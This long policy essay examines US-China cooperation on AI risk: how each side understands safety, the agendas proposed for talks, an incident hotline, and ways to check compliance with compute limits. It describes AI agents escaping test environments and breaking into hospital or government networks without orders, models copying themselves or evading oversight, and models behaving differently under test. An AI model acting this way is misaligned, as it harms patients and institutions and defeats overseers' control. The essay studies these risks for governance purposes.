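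Chinese and Western experts who share these fears can still disagree about where the danger comes from. In Paris in February 2025, Fu said she was more worried by some large companies' completely opaque models than by open-source AI, which lets outsiders find and fix flaws. Bengio, who was with her, thought that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness makes problems easier to spot (CISS, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*; CISS is the Tsinghua centre where Xiao and Sun work). Official Chinese thinking moved somewhat closer to Bengio's view in Framework 2.0, published seven months later.

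### The Capitol Hill meeting

The clearest case of Chinese and American experts giving the same warning in public came on 29 April 2026, two weeks before the Beijing summit. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Xue and Zeng Yi joined by video, and two US-based researchers attended in person: Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong found the discussion sound and informed by evidence, though the chair intervened a little too often. Tsinghua's account, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), describes the event as a joint warning.

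In the remarks MIRI quotes, the two Chinese speakers stressed different things. Zeng said there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue complained that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, which someone could believe without expecting extinction.

The meeting is good evidence that scientists in both countries can describe the danger in the same terms, but much weaker evidence about the governments. Sanders does not speak for the Trump administration, and Tegmark has campaigned for years for a pause that the US government rejects. Still, Xue and Zeng both help lead CnAISDA, China's AI safety body, and they accepted an invitation to talk about extinction in front of American politicians. They probably would not have accepted if the Chinese government had considered the subject forbidden.

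### How far quotations show policy

MIRI's memo of July 2026 has twelve entries, from President Xi to individual scholars, and does not explain how MIRI chose them. Seven come from leaders, diplomats or official texts. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, for example, told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that reckless competition between countries could turn AI into a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. But nobody in those seven entries uses the words "extinction" or "existential". Only Zeng, Andrew Yao and Xiao give warnings in those terms. A reader who skims the memo could easily attribute Zeng's views to Xi.

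The memo also leaves out evidence that would have helped MIRI's case. Framework 2.0 commits its drafters to preventing risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity", which is stronger than any official wording in the memo.

Statements are better evidence of policy when officials repeat them to a Chinese audience and keep the wording from one draft to the next. Warnings about loss of control now meet both conditions. They appeared in both versions of the framework, which Sheehan and Singer think is aimed mainly at readers in China, and Xi raised the risk in Shanghai in July. AI-made weapons have appeared less consistently. TC260 deleted them from a standard in 2024, then gave them a full entry a year later. Neither risk has yet shaped binding rules as much as political content has. The Chinese statements therefore support the conclusion that officials now accept catastrophic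 risk as a proper subject for policy, but not that they put it first.

### The Western range

Western opinion is at least as divided. At one end, some people put extinction first. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures, including Zeng's, for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) still uses the statement to argue for cooperation with China. According to Wong, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, has given a personal estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for the chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades.

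Officials and security experts more often talk about criminals and terrorists. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University reports that European and American experts at the February 2026 conference were converging on misuse by non-state actors and saw an urgent need for better rules. Bessent chose the same subject for the American agenda after the May summit. This focus suits negotiators because neither government has to slow down its own companies or admit that they are the danger.

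American priorities have also changed since the study of 44 documents. Biden's order dealt at length with bias and privacy. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum that, as Xiao describes them, treat AI as a matter of national security. The risks she picks out are cyberattack, threats to critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. Loss of control is not among them, although the documents also promote testing frontier models, which could reveal it. By the summer of 2026, China's president was warning about loss of control in a keynote speech, while the main American documents focused on what people might do with AI.

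President Trump mentions losing the AI race more than any other risk. According to GCSP, he told reporters in July that America's goal must be to "dominate the future". Xue and his interviewer voiced the same fear about China, but the two governments can't reduce this risk together, since the American lead shrinks whenever China catches up.

### One word for safety and security

Even when both sides list the same risks, they may not mean the same thing by "safety". Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety from accidents and security from enemies or disorder, so translators into English have to choose between the two. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) uses "safety" in its official English title, although TC260 is responsible for cybersecurity, a term that also contains *anquan* in Chinese. The companies that signed the December 2024 pledge used *anquan*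 once in the Chinese title but wrote "AI safety and security" in the English version.

A Chinese report about an "AI *anquan* risk" could therefore be about a model that leaks personal data, a chatbot that questions the Party, or an agent that copies itself to another server. Chinese readers can usually tell which from the context. Foreign readers of the English version may not realise that the Chinese term is ambiguous.

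English speakers are not consistent either. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, observe that people sometimes confuse themselves by using the two terms interchangeably. But English speakers can choose between them, and the choice has become political. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration initially avoided the word "safety", and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. This has brought English usage closer to Chinese, since "AI security" in Washington now covers hackers, terrorists and faulty models, much as *anquan* does.

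Sharing a broad word for safety does not help much if each government counts the other among the threats. Xiao gives examples from both countries. Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

### "Secure and controllable"

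The Claude case also shows why the phrase "secure and controllable" is confusing. Arcesati observed that "controllability" can mean independence from foreign technology as well as human control. If a Chinese company replaces an American model with a Chinese one that is somewhat more likely to ignore instructions, its AI becomes more controllable in the first sense but less controllable in the second.

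Xi used both ideas in his Shanghai speech in July 2026, asking countries to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable" and that it is "always under human control". The first phrase probably kept some of its older meaning, because a speechwriter who wanted to make a single point would not have needed both, though the second could be read as an explanation of the first. The announcement of Framework 2.0 similarly promises a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for developing AI. American negotiators who want a promise about human control should therefore ask for "always under human control" and not settle for "secure and controllable".

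"Loss of control" is ambiguous in a different way. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military lawyer Li Qiang, reports that Chinese writers have no established definition of the term for AI. Li quotes one passage of Framework 2.0 that uses it for a machine becoming self-aware and competing with humans for power, and another that uses it for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons escaping existing controls and reaching terrorists. Americans would normally call the second event misuse. The two governments could therefore sign a statement about preventing loss of control while one meant rogue machines and the other meant terrorists learning about these weapons.

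Li suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it helps organise and plan the group's operations as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" is stricter and requires the state to have ordered the particular act. The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same AI accident. OpenAI built the agents that broke into Hugging Face and gave them their tasks, so it arguably had overall control, but it did not have effective control because nobody ordered the break-in. A government that used only the overall control test might decide that control had not been lost and that it had nothing to report.

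Chinese and American experts have been working on such problems for several years. CISS and the Brookings Institution published a joint glossary in August 2024. At a meeting in February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side wrote its own definitions for nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The teams returned to "loss of control" at their Munich meeting in February 2026 (CISS, 2026). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that separate definitions help the teams see where their views of risk differ. That seems the right approach, since a single agreed definition could have hidden the two meanings Li found.

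An essay published by CISS argues that whoever gets a definition of risk accepted as scientific consensus gains a new form of power over how AI develops. Some Chinese readers may therefore distrust categories that come from abroad. But Chinese specialists evidently find at least some of the foreign vocabulary useful. Xiao recommends the three categories of the International AI Safety Report as a plan for the official dialogue, and Xue's three are very similar.

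### The overlaps that survive

Asking whether both governments would regard a particular event as a failure is one way to compare their views without relying on their terminology. The answers below are judgements based on the documents and statements discussed above.

| Event | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen | Failure | Failure |
| An AI agent breaks into a hospital network without orders | Failure | Failure |
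| A faulty AI system makes an accident look like an attack | Failure | Failure |
| AI causes mass unemployment | A problem, but seldom called a safety one | Failure |
| A chatbot describes Taiwan as a democracy | No failure | Failure |
| A Chinese company depends on an American model | No failure | Failure |
| A Chinese model overtakes the best American one | Failure | Success |

The clearest shared concern is misuse by terrorists and criminals. It appears in Framework 2.0, in the American documents of June 2026 and in the statements of Bessent and Xiao, who considers it perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. Cooperation would need one limit, because the sample questions that China Media Project studied treat some academic research and public art as "terrorism and extremism". American officials could work with China to stop terrorists from obtaining pathogens or attacking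 power grids, but they could not accept a Chinese list of who the terrorists are. Xiao also proposes disinformation as a subject, but the same problem of definition arises there much sooner.

Both sides also worry about losing control of AI agents, provided they describe the event itself and don't rely on the phrase "loss of control". This shared concern has grown the most since 2024, when Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades oversight. It is weaker between the governments than among scientists, since Washington has said less about it than Beijing has and neither government has put it first.

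Both sides agree on reliability and transparency, but this gives neither president a reason to negotiate, so these topics are probably best left to engineers and standards bodies. Employment might suit a first meeting, as Xiao suggests, because neither side has secrets to protect on that subject. But talks about jobs would do nothing to prevent the catastrophes that Western advocates worry about.

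## What should the talks produce?

People who fear the same disaster can still want different things from talks. A government worried about terrorists might want a shared method for testing models, a joint police operation or just a phone number to call. Three agendas by scholars at Tsinghua University and two by Western analysts share many practical steps, but each side also asks for things the other doesn't.

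### The Chinese lists

In January 2024, shortly after Biden and Xi agreed to open talks on AI, the Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng suggested topics for the talks in a Chinese magazine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a translation titled *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Wang and Zhu expected little from military subjects. They thought the two countries might voluntarily explain their positions on military AI and discuss how to prevent crises, but that arms control was unachievable in the short term. They pointed out that Washington had removed a passage on human control of nuclear launches from its declaration on military AI. Ten months later, the two presidents affirmed the principle of human control, so at least one military topic proved easier than Wang and Zhu had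 feared.

Wang and Zhu saw more room for cooperation on social governance, which covers problems that AI makes worse within a society, such as privacy, fairness and the digital divide. They wanted the two countries to compare their domestic rules, exchange methods for detecting AI-generated video and text, and fight crime and terrorism together. They also asked both sides not to misuse export controls, and proposed a common text on principles, drawing on Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative. They treated human extinction by superintelligent AI as partly science fiction.

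By May 2026 Chinese scholars had different worries. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, worries most that one government will mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. She therefore wants rehearsals for AI emergencies, and a way for the two governments to talk before anyone knows who caused an incident.

In September Xiao made the list more specific. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled attacks and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither considers acceptable. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to compare testing methods. She also suggested child protection as an easy subject on which to show goodwill.

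Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, proposes the most outcomes. He would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the presidents' nuclear statement, and would extend it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Instead, he would have experts break a nuclear weapons system down into the steps of deployment and decision, identify the risks at each step, and look for red lines that both sides could accept. For example, AI might be allowed to sort radar data but not to recommend a launch.

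Most of Sun's other topics are civilian. He wants the two countries to discuss how education and retraining can help workers whose jobs AI changes. He also proposes joint pilot projects on global public goods, such as climate monitoring, infectious disease forecasting and digital tools for basic education.

### The Western lists

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the two governments to compare regularly how they test and control AI models, and little more. Their initial list has three kinds of risk:

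- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks
- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use
- errors, such as defective code, that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

MacCarthy and Schonander advise against aiming for a treaty "or even shared norms". They would consider red lines only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust. They would also keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

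The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants something more permanent. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely share information about risks, incidents and domestic rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
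4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which Godek and Elmgren take as their model. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The precedent is only partly encouraging. The maritime talks are more than two decades old, but they lapsed after December 2021 and the two militaries had to restart them, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*.

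### Where the lists match

| Item | Chinese lists | Western lists |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing ways to test models | Xiao | MacCarthy and Schonander |
| Shared terms or risk categories | All three | Both |
| Comparing domestic rules | Wang and Zhu | Godek and Elmgren |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Xiao | Godek and Elmgren; MacCarthy and Schonander say "perhaps" |
| AI-enabled crime, terrorism or weapons | All three | MacCarthy and Schonander |
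| Military AI | All three, Sun in most detail | Godek and Elmgren, partly through existing military channels |
| Jobs and other social effects | All three | Neither |
| Joint projects on public goods | Sun | Neither |
| Restraint on export controls | Wang and Zhu; Xiao asks only for no new ones just before talks | Neither |
| Limits on frontier development | None | Neither |

Most of the items both sides want involve exchanging information, which requires each government to give up fairly little. They are also close to what Washington has asked for. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that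 he had kept chip controls out of the alert system he proposed in September.

Only the Chinese lists include shared benefits. This follows from the argument that every country has a right to develop AI, but an American negotiator could see Sun's projects as padding, or as a way to obtain technology. Some of the projects would carry little risk, though, and the dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September is to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). A joint project on disaster forecasting may be worth accepting to keep Chinese experts in the talks, provided it does not take up the time meant for pathogens and cyberattacks.

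Calls for limits on frontier development come from the West, though most Western advocates don't make them. The Center for American Progress wants the talks to explore slowing the most advanced work. None of the Tsinghua scholars asks for this, even though Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, fears AI that improves itself without human engineers. Chinese experts who share that fear may still hesitate to propose a limit that could lock in the American lead.

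Other Americans reject limits. R Street, a free-market think tank, supports talks and crisis channels in *AI Dialogue with China* but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, which it says would let other countries catch up. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at Brookings in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, and replied that "the short answer is no" (China Daily). Lewis thought that the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. Unlike an exchange of information, limits would also require ways to check compliance, such as inspections and declarations of computing power.

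### What former negotiators consider feasible

Kimmel's poll is a rough guide to which topics might survive real negotiations. Seven former US officials and six participants in Track 2 or AI safety work scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

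Four topics led when Kimmel combined the two scores:

- AI that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. A working group could begin by sharing information, which requires little of either government, and move on to closer cooperation.

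The two groups differed mainly on feasibility. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Biological weapons and non-state actors were not among them, so those topics must rank highly because of their value or because the Track 2 group was more optimistic. The former officials may have rated nuclear risk highly because the two presidents had already reached an agreement on it.

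It is hard to say which group is the better judge. The former officials know how Chinese negotiators behave, but their experience dates from when Beijing paid less attention to AI risk. Track 2 participants know more about current Chinese thinking, but they mostly hear it from people who chose to join safety talks.

The poll is weak evidence. With only seven raters, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, which could easily change the order of the topics. Kimmel also reports no Chinese officials among the participants, a serious gap because feasibility depends on what Beijing will accept. The topics came from the study of 44 documents and from coverage of the planned dialogue, so joint projects like Sun's may never have been on the list. Xiao's agenda is better evidence for the leading topics, since she too would start with non-state actors who misuse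 AI for cyberattacks or biology.

### A break-in at a hospital

Both sides' lists include an incident channel, which could carry a warning in a case like this one. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. Without being told to, the agent escapes from its test environment, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, and locks doctors out of their patients' records.

A similar but less harmful incident happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown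 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

That delay shows that the warning could fail first at the company, because Washington cannot call Beijing about an escape that the company has not noticed or reported. Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, who propose a design for the channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, accept that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home. They would start on the channel anyway, because it will also take time to build.

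In Elmgren and Koh's design, the State Department would make the call with technical help from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI already has agreements to evaluate the main American developers' models before release, so its staff would know whom to ask about the agent. China's foreign ministry would answer with support from the Cyberspace Administration, which could instead take the call itself to save time. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are more likely to disrupt military contacts.

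Many agencies have a claim to the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or pairs of bodies that could contribute, none of them clearly in charge of the subject, and describes a parallel problem in China. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident.

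Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The Chengdu break-in clearly endangers lives, but a cautious official might decide that one hospital does not need a large-scale response. By the time the agent reached ten hospitals, the warning would be much less useful. Since a call commits neither side to anything, it makes sense to set the threshold low.

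The caller would share technical facts over the channel and leave out intelligence, blame and wider disputes about AI. In this case, the Americans could say when the agent escaped, what task it had, which internet addresses it is using and how to block it. They would not need to reveal the model's weights. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends a similar approach, which he calls "selective sharing" (China Daily).

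The most awkward information to share is the software flaw the agent used to get in. The hospital needs to fix it, but until everyone else has fixed it too, Chinese hackers could use it against American hospitals. Washington might therefore explain how to block the agent but withhold the details of the flaw until a fix is available.

**How Beijing tells an accident from an attack.** A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident, so a bare denial is weak evidence. Details that let the hospital end the break-in are more convincing, because an attacker who supplied them would be giving up the attack. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials start out thinking an accident and an attack are equally likely.

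| What Washington does | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after an attack | Resulting belief in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies an attack | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Sends details that end the break-in | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Does not send such details | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. When the starting odds are even, each figure is the chance of the message after an accident divided by the sum of its chances in the two cases. For the useful warning, that is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent.

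The last row shows a danger in having a channel. Beijing would then expect a warning, so silence would look like guilt. If the company hid the escape for three months and Chinese investigators found the agent first, Beijing would find an innocent explanation harder to believe than if there had been no channel. Rules that make companies report such incidents quickly to their own governments are therefore nearly as important as the channel.

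Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. But it may not be clear during the first call whether an incident is an attack, so the staff would sometimes have to handle incidents that turn out to be attacks.

Disagreements would probably begin once the hospital was safe. American officials would want to fix the weakness that let the agent escape and find out whether Chinese agents had it too. Chinese officials would want to know who was responsible. Sun's agenda includes accountability when AI causes harm, and Beijing might ask the company for an explanation or compensation. The channel that Elmgren and Koh propose imposes no enforceable commitments, so Washington could refuse. The review that Godek and Elmgren want after each incident would let Beijing press its demand, but it would also give Washington a reason to say less.

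The dispute would be different if a Chinese model caused harm in the United States. Suppose someone downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it as an agent, which then breaks into the network of a hospital in Ohio. The Chinese government may not know who is running the agent, and the developer cannot switch it off. Americans would ask why the developer had published the model. Chinese officials could easily take that question as another attempt to hold back their industry.

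Beijing might also send warnings about events that Washington did not consider incidents. Wang and Zhu wanted joint work against crime and terrorism partly to protect "political stability", and an official who shared that aim could use the line to report a wave of AI-made videos criticising the Party. Agreeing in advance on a written list of reportable events would prevent many of these warnings.

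### Unanswered calls

A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line meant for such crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

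Earlier calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline also went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh, in 1999, after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan. China also left the defence line unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Even when both sides are willing, a call on that line takes 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for responding to an AI agent moving through hospital networks.

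*Call me maybe*, a study by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, finds great uncertainty about whether hotlines help to manage crises. It argues that they are still worth having because even a small chance of limiting a nuclear war has enormous value. It also warns that cyber operations could disable existing hotlines. A hotline for reporting rogue AI agents would therefore need to run on equipment that such agents could not easily reach.

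The Cold War offers a better precedent. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) drew on it soon after the Geneva talks. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, not to join the fighting. An AI channel would have much the same job, explaining an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusion, but the Cold War hotline worked because both leaders wanted it to.

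Supporters of an AI channel reply that routine use would build the habit of answering. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Elmgren and Koh propose keeping the channel in use with regular exchanges about minor matters. The staff would get to know one another, learn what the other side means by its terms and notice when the equipment fails.

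This reply is only partly convincing. Practice helps when officials do not know whom to call or how to read a message, but the Chinese military knew how to answer Austin and did not. The maritime safety talks also lapsed, after about two decades of practice.

A stronger reply is that refusing to answer in the Chengdu case would mainly hurt China, because the caller has information that could save Chinese patients. In 2023, by contrast, the caller wanted to talk to a government that was embarrassed and angry. An analyst interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) said that China usually prefers private, direct messages when it is genuinely worried about escalation. Its past silence may therefore mean that it did not expect those crises to escalate.

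The same reasoning is less reassuring about the hospital in Ohio, where Washington would be asking for help and Beijing would have something to explain, much as in 2023. An incident channel is therefore likely to work better for warnings than for complaints. The two governments should agree that if either learns that a company under its jurisdiction has caused an incident, it will call the other without waiting for the other to call. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would show whether each side was keeping to that rule before lives depended on it.

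## Why does checking compliance matter more in the Western case?

Much of what Chinese advocates want from talks is easy to observe. Beijing can see whether Washington has announced a new chip control or joined a project to help poorer countries. Western advocates who want limits on AI development need to know that companies in another country have not trained a certain kind of model, which is harder to check. If American companies held back while Chinese companies secretly carried on, the United States would lose its lead and the shared danger would remain. China would face a similar risk if American companies broke the agreement. How far either country can rely on the other's promise to limit AI therefore depends largely on how well it can check compliance.

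More ambitious agreements need more checking. Governments can share testing methods or warn each other about accidents without inspecting anything, but they can hardly agree to a pause without inspections.

### A promise that turned on intent

Nobody could check compliance with the 2015 agreement on hacking, because it depended on the hackers' intent. It banned stealing trade secrets only "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it did not cover ordinary spying. Under the agreement, Chinese hackers could copy the design of an American jet engine to help their air force, but not to help a maker of airliners. Investigators might trace the hackers and list the stolen files, but the files would be the same in both cases. Kimmel sees this as a warning for AI, since each country already accuses the other of having bad intentions for its most advanced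 models.

A promise not to build AI "for domination" would fail in the same way. A promise to limit the number of calculations used to train any model has a better chance, because inspectors can estimate that number, but the limit would still have to be set at the right level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that a country could comply perfectly with a technical rule that does nothing to reduce the danger.

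### What inspectors could measure

Most proposals for checking compliance rely on measuring computing power, because frontier models need a great deal of it and large data centres are hard to hide. The amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, say inspectors must confirm that each country uses its declared computers as it says it does and has no large undeclared ones.

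*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready 20 hardware methods are. The table combines those ratings with the assessments by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it measures | What it could reveal | How to cheat | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring large clusters | Number, type and location of chips | A country's total computing power | Leave a site off the list | Usable now |
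| Inspecting data centres | Equipment, power use, records of jobs | Layout and security of the site | Move the work elsewhere | Usable now, but needs many staff |
| Monitoring chips | Location, calculations, data traffic | Code and training methods, unless the analysis is confidential | Tamper with the device or disguise the work | Location soon, the rest after more research |
| Testing models under agreed rules | Dangerous abilities | What the model can do and where it is weak | Submit a different model | Tests exist, but proof of which model is in use needs research |
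| Protecting whistleblowers | What employees know | Potentially any secret they hold | Use a few loyal people | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |

### Declarations and inspections

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the computing a customer has used, which multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached, and the number of seconds they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 calculations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, do about 10^25 calculations. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk at that level.

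A developer could halve its reported total by reporting a speed of 20 per cent, so inspectors would need an independent measurement, such as electricity use. It could also split the work into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an older open model, as 58 jobs, each below a reporting limit. Cloud companies would notice only if they compared their customer records.

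On-site inspectors could rerun some of a company's declared jobs and check whether the results matched. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI include this in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), along with continuous measurements of power, heat and network traffic. A small sample can be enough. If 1 per cent of the declared jobs were false and inspectors reran 300 at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false job (1 − 0.99^300). But they would need a computer that both sides trusted, and the company would have to let that computer process its code and data.

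Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape outside detection, measuring size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A government might be able to hide even a site with 100,000 chips, though doing so would be difficult.

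The MIRI treaty would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which is over 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips rather than searching for buildings. That should work for new chips because very few factories can make them, though inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Older chips are harder to track. Public records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

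### Monitoring the chips

A chip's location is the easiest thing to monitor. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing. A meter inside the chip could count its calculations, but leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If they started now, the meters would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

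Engineers could add external devices to existing chips sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a data centre's traffic for later checking, but the design is only an outline so far. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers still have to find out whether they can make enough of these devices and whether the devices can handle enough traffic.

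Sensors could measure electricity instead. Software that reads power use and other signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no systematic test against operators who disguised their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is early work on this problem. It uses recordings of the current in Nvidia chips, some of which were secretly training a model while appearing to serve users.

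Both countries would also have to trust whoever made the monitor. Chinese experts already worry about backdoors in Nvidia's H200, so Beijing is unlikely to accept a monitor that an American company has built into the chip. Ansari thinks even a powerful state could not tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, but could affect all of them by planting a weakness in the design. An external device that both sides had examined seems more acceptable. It should only observe, because if it could also switch off Chinese chips remotely, Washington could use it as a weapon.

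How soon governments could check compliance depends on the rule. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that they could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Ansari is less optimistic and finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. The two assessments are compatible because the Oxford estimate depends on an effort that neither government has announced.

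### Tests and whistleblowers

Testing seems less intrusive than inspection, but a test result applies only to the model the company hands over. That model could behave more cautiously than the one the company releases. Baker and colleagues therefore treat identifying the model, data and code as a large part of checking compliance with any rule. Once inspectors know which model they have, they can run whatever tests the two sides have agreed on.

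Whistleblowers need no new technology and can report any kind of violation. Their usefulness depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Training a frontier model secretly would probably involve hundreds of engineers, builders and suppliers, so a whistleblower is more likely to expose it than a small project. But both countries imprison people who pass secrets to the other, so an agreement would have to create a narrow, protected way to report. An engineer in China would have less reason to trust that protection, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Whistleblowing would therefore probably work better against American cheating than Chinese cheating.

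### Plan A

The most detailed proposal that relies on these methods is Plan A, which comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. It calls Plan A a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The summaries by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describe these steps:

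1. Each government publicly declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country may send auditors to the other's sites.
4. By 2029, all new training runs stop for a time, while existing models continue to serve users.
5. Training resumes under shared rules. Companies publish their algorithms, and both countries raise the permitted level of ability together.

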